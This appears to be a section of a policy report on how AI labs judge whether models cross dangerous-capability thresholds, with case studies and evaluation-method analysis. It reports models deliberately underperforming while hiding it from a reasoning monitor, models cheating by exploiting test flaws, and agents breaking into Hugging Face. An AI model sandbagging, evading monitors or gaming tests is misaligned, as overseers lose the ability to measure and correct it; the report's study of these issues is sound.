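Before a test, OpenAI sets performance levels that would indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. The Frontier Governance Framework describes these levels without giving the numbers. Staff then consider other evidence, such as expert opinion and the quality of the tests, and reach a "holistic judgment". OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. Doing so every time would give it a clear rule for ambiguous results, but the company hasn't promised to do it again.

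Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", which a model should reach before it reaches a critical level. These can combine test results, expert assessments and other information. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company investigates how close it is to the critical level. If staff decide that the model is still far away and the risk is acceptable, they may update the threshold. This is sensible if the threshold was set so low that every model would trigger it, but it also allows a company to move a limit after a model has reached it, much as Palm Beach changed its rule for dents during the count. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

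Anthropic has committed to less in advance. It says in its policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low, using whatever evidence suits the case. Anthropic recognizes that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate.

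A strong argument can include evidence that a fixed cutoff would miss, such as signs that a model scored well only because it had seen the questions before. But "strong" is as open to interpretation as "clear indication of the intent of the voter", and the developer making the argument wants to sell the model.

After a model crosses a threshold, the company must decide whether its safeguards are good enough, and that decision can depend on what competitors do. Google DeepMind may take into account that a rival's public model is equally capable and less well protected, because releasing another would then add little danger. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards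 more protective. Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

There is a reasonable argument for this, since a company that holds back alone may not make anyone safer. But it means the same model could need different safeguards in June than in March because another company released something in April. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several developers measure risk against one another, standards could fall across the industry without any single company appearing to lower its own very far.

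### Written policies and actual decisions

Every Florida county worked from the same statute, yet counties judged unclear ballots differently. AI developers could likewise adopt identical thresholds and still judge unclear test results differently. They could also keep their current, differently worded thresholds and agree about nearly every model, if their staff had similar ideas of what is dangerous.

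A company with a vague public policy may still have an internal document with exact cutoffs, which it keeps private because publishing them would reveal too much about a weapon or help someone train a model to the test. Several developers share more information with government institutes than they put in their reports. Even when a published policy is precise, managers may not follow it when a launch is due. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their study that written commitments may not match what companies do.

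Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic has continued to test its models' cyber abilities, even though its Responsible Scaling Policy does not say what result would require stronger safeguards. Readers who see only the policy might assume that Anthropic does not consider the risk of cyberattacks at all, while those who see only the test results might assume that a high enough score would automatically trigger a response.

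## How labs decided whether particular models had crossed a threshold

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical, the higher of its two levels for cyberattacks. The company had come to that view the night before, after several days of internal tests, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI found that Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later, it released Astra, the first model it had rated Critical.

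OpenAI had written the rule well before it tested Astra. A model crosses the threshold if it can exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. OpenAI has not published a number for "many" or a test for "hardened".

The company took precautions while it was still unsure. In August it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and it began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests. It had already stopped some training for two weeks after its agents, not including Astra, broke into Hugging Face in July. It did not restart one large training run until August 28.

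OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains most of the evidence for the final rating. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because Astra's training data could have included information about the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different published one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a newer set from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this set than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

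OpenAI also retired the hacking tests it had used to assess the High level, because recent models had scored too close to the maximum. That was sensible, but it meant that the company judged its first Critical model largely on recently adopted tests.

The most direct evidence came from lab tests in which Astra attacked real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. The experts could supervise for safety but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had built an attack that ran code outside the browser's sandbox, the barrier that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. In a separate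 test, Astra took 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

A strict evaluator could have rejected the first browser attack because the target was not fully protected. OpenAI repeated the test on the right target, so it didn't have to argue about how to count the first attack. Experts stepped in halfway through, which someone could still object to, but they told Astra only which version to attack, not how to attack it. When an evaluator can rerun a flawed test, doing so is usually better than any rule for scoring the flawed run.

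Irregular, an outside AI security company, reached a more qualified conclusion. It ran Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest. One of its successes was against a browser engine with the sandbox turned off. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

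OpenAI reported Irregular's finding in the system card and still rated the model Critical. Both results could be right, since the testers used different targets and "fully hardened" may be a higher standard than "hardened". Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI withheld the names and configurations of the products Astra broke into. OpenAI had good reason to do so, since some of those products may still be vulnerable.

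A careful reader could have rated the model no higher than High on the same evidence. The published expert tests cover one browser and one operating system, which is not obviously "many", although Irregular's tests added flaws in databases and phones. The framework also requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the system card has no item-by-item comparison of the evidence with that wording. In its plain-language summary, OpenAI described a model that can attack many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to satisfy than "without human intervention". OpenAI was probably simplifying, because it printed the full rule in the same documents. But the decision depended on expert judgment about what the rule's words meant.

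OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group advised that the safeguards were sufficient for release, and the company's leaders made the final decision. They relied on a longer safeguards report that OpenAI has not published. Outside testers supplied evidence but had no vote.

In response to the rating, OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, added a monitor that could pause a user's session if Astra appeared to act without permission, and trained Astra to refuse more requests. In tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards also affected legitimate users. Security workers often write a small demonstration attack to check whether a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests for these demonstrations under its ordinary settings and 92 percent for users approved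 through a program called Daybreak Blue.

### Cautious scoring in biology

OpenAI has more explicit rules for biology. It uses four tests to judge whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat. Each test has a numerical cutoff, usually based on human experts' scores. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counted every refusal as correct.

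| Test | Cutoff | Score if refusals are wrong | Score if refusals are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded the cutoff on two tests by the first method and three by the second. OpenAI used the second, as it had for earlier models, and treated Astra as High "precautionarily". The reasoning is that someone may find a way around the refusals.

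SecureBio, which also tested Astra, instead leaves refused questions out of the score. The tacit-knowledge test has 60 questions. If OpenAI asked each one once, Astra answered 38 correctly and refused 16, so SecureBio's method would give 38 out of 44, or 86 percent. That is also over the cutoff, so only the least cautious method would have changed the result for this test.

It would not necessarily have changed the rating. The individual tests had numerical rules, but combining the results took judgment. OpenAI does not state how many of the four tests a model must pass to count as High, and it was considering retiring two of them because recent models did so well on them. It also said that laboratory studies with human participants might eventually change the conclusion.

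OpenAI retired two of its three tests for the Critical level in biology and added three new ones. In one of the retired tests, a model had to pick which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. Some earlier versions of the model had inferred that only one answer was right because a setting in the test software contained "single_true". The other retired test graded designs against another model's predictions rather than laboratory results.

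These are good reasons to replace a test. But OpenAI called its new cutoffs preliminary, based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and expected to change them as it learned more. A company that chooses a new test and cutoff while assessing a model could choose them so that the model scores below the cutoff. OpenAI reduced that worry by publishing results from the old tests one last time. Astra scored 0 percent against a cutoff of 30 on the protein test and about 11 percent against a cutoff of 90 on the other, so it was below Critical on both the old and new tests.

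### GPT-6.2 Astra and the British test

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, 2026. The company again rated the model Critical for cyberattacks and High for biology. It also rated the model High for AI self-improvement, a level GPT-6 Astra had not reached in September. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) credited OpenAI with admitting this "rather than dodging", but doubted that the added monitoring and alignment checks would be enough in a situation where they mattered most.

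The best outside evidence for the cyber rating was published two weeks later in the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the government institute spent five months building, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier networks of this kind contained a weak route for the model to find, but the institute planted none in Zero Energy.

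*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, taking a median of 15.4 hours and costing a median of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs but took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, failed every time. The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

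The results are so lopsided that the scoring rule hardly matters. If the 12 attempts were independent, a model that succeeds every time very probably has a true success rate above 75 percent on that network, well over any cutoff a developer is likely to choose. Leaving unfinished runs out of GPT-6 Astra's total could have made a difference in a closer case, but here it would matter only if many runs had failed to finish.

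It is harder to settle what the network represented. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three limits: the institute turned off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Turning off the safeguards suits a test of what a model can do. The missing defenders matter more, because a real company might notice an intruder active for 15 hours. The head start also weakens the claim that the models got in entirely on their own.

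Even so, the test provides evidence that OpenAI lacked. The experts' work on the browser and operating system mainly helps show whether Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws. Zero Energy helps show whether a model can plan and carry out a whole attack from a general goal, which is the other way to reach Critical. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, describes the aim as testing whether models can discover and exploit an attack path on their own. Results from one network cannot show that models could do this to most well-defended companies.

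The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, just before that model's release. The institute published its support for the September rating of GPT-6 Astra almost three months after customers had begun using GPT-6 Astra. If the institute had disagreed with the rating, OpenAI would have been correcting a decision already in effect.

Outside testing led OpenAI to change the safeguards before the November release. The nonprofit SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biological ability and no distinct jump. But with OpenAI's separate biological filters turned off, an early version rarely refused requests to help evade the screening meant to catch dangerous biological orders. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused every such request in the test.

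### Anthropic's and Google's models

Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, the comparable models from Anthropic and Google, cannot be placed on OpenAI's scale. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, and Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm. Google could therefore put Gemini 4 Argon below its threshold while OpenAI rated an equally capable model Critical, without either company making a mistake.

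In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AI Security Institute simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Without a threshold to apply, Anthropic would have to decide case by case whether such a result called for stronger safeguards.

In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its alert threshold for cyberattacks, which Google had set in advance below the critical level. The model had not reached the critical level, but Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. OpenAI's August announcement about Astra served a similar purpose, but OpenAI made it because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold itself.

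General benchmark scores can't replace a direct comparison of two companies' models. Even within cybersecurity, a model may improve greatly in one skill and hardly at all in another. Irregular found that average success in long attack scenarios rose from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra, while success at evading detection rose only from 51 to 52 percent. Two companies' models with the same overall score could differ at least as much. Running them on the same network would test this directly, but by December 1 the AI Security Institute had published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. It expected to test other labs' models later.

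### Claude Opus 4 and a written rule for doubt

Anthropic faced an unclear result in May 2025, when it was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the same policy, Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed this threshold if it could not show that the model was safely below it.

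In one of the tests, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. The test measured the quality of the written plans, not whether participants could carry them out. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold, but that it could not rule this out as it had for every earlier model.

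Under the policy, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Anthropic activated ASL-3 on May 22. It added classifiers that scan conversations for help with such weapons, and it tightened security for the model's weights, partly by limiting how quickly data could leave its systems. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the older, weaker standard.

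This is the clearest case of a lab using a rule it had written beforehand to settle doubt. Anthropic only had to decide whether the evidence ruled the danger out, not whether a ratio of two and a half counted as "significantly" helping someone. Its own staff thought the evidence did not rule the danger out. That decision still takes judgment, since experts may disagree about whether a result is reassuring. But in unclear cases, the rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to release the model with weaker safeguards.

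On May 14, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic revised its policy so that its security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with unusual access to its systems. The threshold stayed the same, but the safeguards it triggered became easier to provide. As in Palm Beach, the timing made it hard for outsiders to tell whether the change was a sensible correction or a convenient one.

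### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. The argument was about which safeguards had to follow, and nobody seriously objected to the decision to treat the model as High.

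OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes safeguards against people misusing a model and safeguards against a misaligned model, which acts against its developers' intentions by, for instance, hiding its abilities or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that the High rating required both kinds and accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the second. Such a release could also have violated California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks.

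OpenAI read the framework differently, arguing that the safeguards against misalignment were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without human direction. The company acknowledged the wording was ambiguous. It told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, which measure related skills, and that its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It was confident that it had complied with the law.

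Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project also questioned whether OpenAI could show that the model lacked autonomy without a direct test for it.

The wording allows OpenAI's reading, which makes some sense because a model that cannot act for long without direction is less able to carry out an attack of its own. But OpenAI could have clarified the wording months earlier. Instead, it explained its narrower reading in the report on the model it was releasing, when it already knew the test results and which reading would let the release go ahead.

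OpenAI also treated two similar doubts in opposite ways. It could not rule out that the model had High cyber ability, so it assumed that it did. It had only indirect evidence about the model's autonomy, but it accepted its experts' opinion that the model fell short of the threshold. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cyber ability, it would have needed the additional safeguards under either side's reading of the framework.

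### What these decisions can support

When OpenAI and Anthropic were unsure whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, both assumed that it had, so a rule requiring this is workable. Only Anthropic had committed to doing so in advance. Their reasons were similar, as both considered a needless precaution less harmful than a mistaken release.

Caution is easier when the safeguards are nearly ready, as they were for Claude Opus 4. The delays to Astra are better evidence that a lab will accept a setback to be cautious, although the break-in at Hugging Face had already given OpenAI strong reasons to slow down. Outsiders also learn less from a cautious rating than from a firm one, because a lab may say "cannot rule out" about a model that is almost certainly dangerous or about one whose tests were too weak to show anything.

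These cases can't show how often labs bend their rules. Most come from two companies, which wrote most of the accounts themselves and chose what to publish. In most of the cases, the lab also decided that a model had crossed a threshold, or might have crossed it. When a lab quietly resolves doubt in its own favor, it announces nothing, and outsiders have much less reason to study the decision.

Those unexamined decisions also rest on the weakest evidence, since a model may score low because testers failed to draw out its full ability or because it deliberately underperformed. In one of OpenAI's experiments, GPT-6 Astra was told to do worse on questions about dangerous subjects, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When it was also told to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes, though the same monitor had caught nearly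 all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it tried to underperform secretly.

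## How much the test setup and scoring rule change an AI result

A low score can come from a weak model or a weak test. Evaluators can find out which by rerunning the same model with one part of the procedure changed, such as the computing budget, the harness or the scoring rule. Some of these changes barely affect the score, while others determine whether any model can pass.

### The budget for a simulated network attack

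The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Nobody defends the network, and a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. An evaluator can score a run by how many steps the model completes or by whether it completes all 32.

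AISI limits each run to a set number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), and performance was still rising at the higher limit. The gain is probably in the average number of steps completed, which is how AISI usually plots progress on this network. A 59 percent gain would take a model from ten steps to about 16.

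The budget matters even more for full completions. In the tests behind AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the network attack on a budget below 30 million tokens. Suppose two evaluators agree that any full completion puts a model over the threshold, but one stops each run at 10 million tokens and the other at 100 million. The evaluator with the smaller budget would have cleared every model in those tests, including any that completed the attack with more tokens.

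In AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens a model needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are usually the ones that most resemble a serious attack. On a set of narrower cyber tasks, AISI estimated that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete tasks that would take a skilled person about two hours 80 percent of the time. With 50 million tokens, the task length at the same success rate rose to about 14 hours.

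Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget than older ones. AISI found that progress among models from the past year was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Testing with a small budget therefore understates capabilities most for the newest models, the ones a developer is deciding whether to release.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two reasons why the institute still tracks progress with the 2.5-million limit. A constant limit lets readers compare models over time, and without the limit the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can manage. These are good reasons to use the limit for charting progress, but they don't apply to a threshold decision, where the question is what a determined attacker could get the model to do.

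Using more tokens doesn't always improve scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger token budgets than usual on five tests outside cybersecurity. The gains below are averages, in percentage points except for HealthBench, which has its own point scale.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain |
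|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small software gains are weak evidence that token budgets don't matter there, because the usual budgets were already large. The HealthBench result is more informative, since models hardly improved with over 600 times as many tokens. The mathematics gain varied widely between models and is based on only 12 problems. An evaluator has to check on each test whether scores have stopped rising.

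### Two reports on Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It finished in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later reported that Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 runs.

AISI's result rose from three completions to six after the institute received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the model. McFadyen and colleagues confirm that AISI tested two checkpoints. Both reports used budgets of up to 100 million tokens, so a larger budget does not explain the increase. The two results therefore come from different sets of model weights with the same name, not from one model tested under different procedures.

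The completions alone are also weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. If both had a true success rate of 45 percent, two sets of ten runs would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Stronger evidence comes from a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which the earlier checkpoint could not complete and the newer one completed in 3 of 10 runs.

Both checkpoints cross the threshold if the rule counts any full completion, but only the newer one does if the rule requires success in at least half the runs. A developer that tests an early checkpoint and releases a later one could report a result that is accurate for the checkpoint it tested but not for the one it released.

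AISI also gave some models fewer long runs than others. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, while Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two of OpenAI's Codex models each had five. The additional runs for this second group stopped at 10 million tokens, too early for a full completion. The number of long runs has little effect on the average number of steps, but it does affect the chance of seeing a full completion. A model that finishes 5 percent of long runs has a 40 percent chance of at least one completion in ten runs and a 23 percent chance in five. AISI published the run counts, so anyone who uses the results for a threshold, as Anterola and colleagues do in their proposal for a common floor, can account for the difference.

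### The same model in a different harness

The largest recent harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests whether models can work out how unfamiliar games operate. The comparison is clean, though the benchmark doesn't test dangerous capabilities. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 99.9 percent in another, called the Provider Adapter. The standard harness carried forward only the notes that Astra saved. The Provider Adapter also preserved the model's internal reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that it could reuse earlier work. The higher score cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

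Changing the harness affected the score more than changing how much the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none", and 34 points lower in the standard harness with reasoning at maximum.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed 99.9 percent for Astra beside 7.8 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's own harness with two changed settings, but many readers saw only the two numbers, and TNW acknowledged that its launch coverage had repeated them without the caveat. With the standard harness for both models, the score rises from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large gain, but 55 points instead of 92. OpenAI knew how much the settings could matter, because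 it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) in July, more than a month before the launch.

A developer benefits from the harness that gives the higher score when advertising a model, but a weaker harness is more convenient when testing for dangerous capabilities, because a high score can mean delays and expensive safeguards. To its credit, OpenAI recommends strong harnesses for capability tests and asks outside evaluators to try its models at least once in Codex, its coding agent.

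Harnesses don't always matter this much. In February, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in a much simpler harness, and GPT-5 in Codex and in one of METR's own harnesses. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat the simpler harness in 50.7 percent of the samples, and Codex beat METR's harness in 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code barely changed its result.

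METR had looked for technical faults in tasks where Claude Code or Codex did much worse than the usual harness. In some, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR re-scored those runs. This check could only help Claude Code and Codex, which makes the finding that they still didn't beat the usual harness more convincing.

The two findings are compatible. METR swapped one working harness for another, whereas ARC Prize changed how much of its earlier reasoning a model could keep. OpenAI similarly found that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's simulated networks when the harness preserved the relevant context during long runs. A harness probably matters most when it takes away something the task needs, and evaluators may not know what that is until they try another harness.

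### Repeated answers and different graders

Even with the same model, budget and harness, evaluators have to decide which answer to grade. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers in a run and, on most tests, counted the run as a success if any answer was correct. Scores were 6.4 points higher on FrontierMath and 17.3 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam than when only the first submission counted. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the software showed the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not.

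McFadyen and colleagues also tried grading only the first or the last answer in runs without feedback. Scores fell on most tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept their correct answers and the scores did not change.

Whether to score a model on its best attempt depends on whether a real user could tell which attempt worked. Someone breaking into a network usually knows when they have succeeded, so it makes sense to count a run in which the ninth attempt succeeds. But a novice with nine versions of a laboratory procedure may be unable to tell which one is correct. Counting the best of the nine would then credit the model with help that the novice could not use.

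The choice of grader also affects scores. A program can check whether an answer passes a fixed set of tests, while a person or another AI model can judge the work as a whole. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that AI agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored holistically than when it is scored by an algorithm. Software can pass every automatic test and still have faults that a careful reader would notice.

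That comparison involves two standards, so it doesn't measure how often two graders with the same standard would disagree. NORC's review of Florida's ballots could measure that because several coders examined the same cards. METR has several people review runs in which a model may have cheated, but it doesn't report how often they disagree. For dangerous-capability tests, the evidence on graders is much weaker than the evidence on budgets.

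Government institutes have agreed on ways to check an AI grader's judgments. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union, sets these out in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Under this guidance, evaluators should compare an AI grader's judgments with those of people on a representative sample, and they may also use several graders and calculate how often they agree. The guidance contains no results from joint tests, so it doesn't show how closely two institutes would agree after following it. The network could measure that by having several members independently grade the same recorded runs.

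### When a model exploits the scoring

METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete half the time, depends on whether evaluators count runs in which the model cheated. The first estimate was about 13 hours. It fell to about six hours after human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests.

The effect was far larger for GPT-5.6 Sol. Besides counting the cheating runs as failures or as successes, METR (2026) tried leaving them out.

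| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving out the disputed runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting the runs as failures can understate a model's ability, since it may take a shortcut on a task it could have completed without one. The estimate of over 270 hours is mostly a guess about tasks that METR did not have, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

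METR's usual rule is the most defensible, because a run in which the model found the expected answer in hidden files is no evidence that the model can do the work. Using a rule it had already adopted also protected METR from suspicion of picking the most convenient number. But the rule works only on cheating that METR detects, and METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

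METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion was reasonable, but the scoring rule did not determine it. Another evaluator with the same three estimates and less confidence in the trend could have said it was unable to rule out that Sol had reached the threshold.

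### Ten runs or sixty

The number of runs can change a verdict. Suppose two labs test the same model on the same simulated network, and in each run the model has a 5 percent chance of completing the whole attack, independently of the other runs. Both labs count any full success as crossing the threshold. Lab A makes ten runs and has about a 40 percent chance of finding that the model crosses it, while Lab B makes 60 runs and has about a 95 percent chance.

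If p is the chance of success in one run, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose two labs test the same model under the same written rule, which says the model has a dangerous capability if it completes a task at least once. The model succeeds on 5 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent. Lab A makes 10 attempts, so its chance of seeing at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Lab B makes 60 attempts, so its chance is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. The labs will reach different verdicts about 59 percent of the time.

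Two labs can follow exactly the same procedure and still reach inconsistent verdicts if they make too few runs. With ten runs each, each lab's verdict would be close to a coin toss, and the labs would disagree 48 percent of the time. With 60 runs each, they would disagree about 9 percent of the time.

Suppose another 5 percent of runs have unclear results, perhaps because the model needed a hint or reached its goal through a flaw in the test software. A strict lab would count these runs as failures, while a lenient one would count them as successes.

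| Scoring | Chance of crossing in 10 runs | Chance of crossing in 60 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 95% |
| Loose | 65% | 99.8% |

Scoring makes little difference in the 60-run column because the rule requires only one success, and Lab B will almost certainly see at least one clean success in that many runs. If the rule required at least five, the chance of crossing the threshold would be about 18 percent under strict scoring and 73 percent under loose scoring. More runs reduce the effect of luck, but they don't determine what counts as a success.

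McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two independent runs, which guards against a lucky success. That rule is sensible for studying progress, but it is less suitable as a danger threshold because one lucky success is enough for an attacker. It would reduce Lab A's chance of flagging the 5 percent model from 40 percent to 9 percent.

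Suppose Lab A sees two successes in its ten runs. The measured rate is 20 percent, but the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 56 percent. A model at the lower end would produce two or more successes only 2.5 percent of the time, and a model at the upper end would produce two or fewer just as rarely. Lab A's result is therefore compatible with a model that succeeds once in 40 attempts and with one that succeeds more than half the time.

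Requiring the lower end of this interval to be above zero would not make a lab's rule more rigorous, because the requirement is equivalent to the "any full success" rule. With one success in n runs, the lower end is 1 − 0.975^(1/n), which is always above zero. For one success in ten runs, it is about 0.0025.

A better rule would specify a threshold success rate and whether the lab has to show that the model is above or below it. If the threshold is 5 percent and the lab has to show that the model is above it, the lower end of the confidence interval must exceed 5 percent, which takes at least three successes in ten runs or eight in 60. With ten runs, that rule would miss a model with a true success rate of 20 percent about two times in three. If the lab instead has to show that the model is below 5 percent, it needs at least 72 runs without a single success. Ten runs without a success are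 compatible with a true rate as high as 31 percent, so they wouldn't be enough under this standard for a developer that promises to treat a model as dangerous until it can rule the danger out, as Anthropic did before releasing Claude Opus 4.

These calculations concern one network. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Sixty runs on a single network may therefore measure a model's performance on that network very precisely but provide little evidence about its performance on another. For a threshold that mentions "many" hardened systems, six runs on each of ten networks would usually be more useful.

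### Which choices have to match

The scoring has to be the same in any comparison. The international network's guidance requires the same criteria and graders for every model, because otherwise scores may differ only because the graders did. For the tests described here, that means agreeing on which submission counts and how to treat hints, shortcuts, refusals and unfinished runs.

Evaluators also have to use the same tasks, feedback, token budget and number of runs, and identify the exact checkpoint and its safeguard settings. Even then, two labs should compare their uncertainty intervals as well as their success rates.

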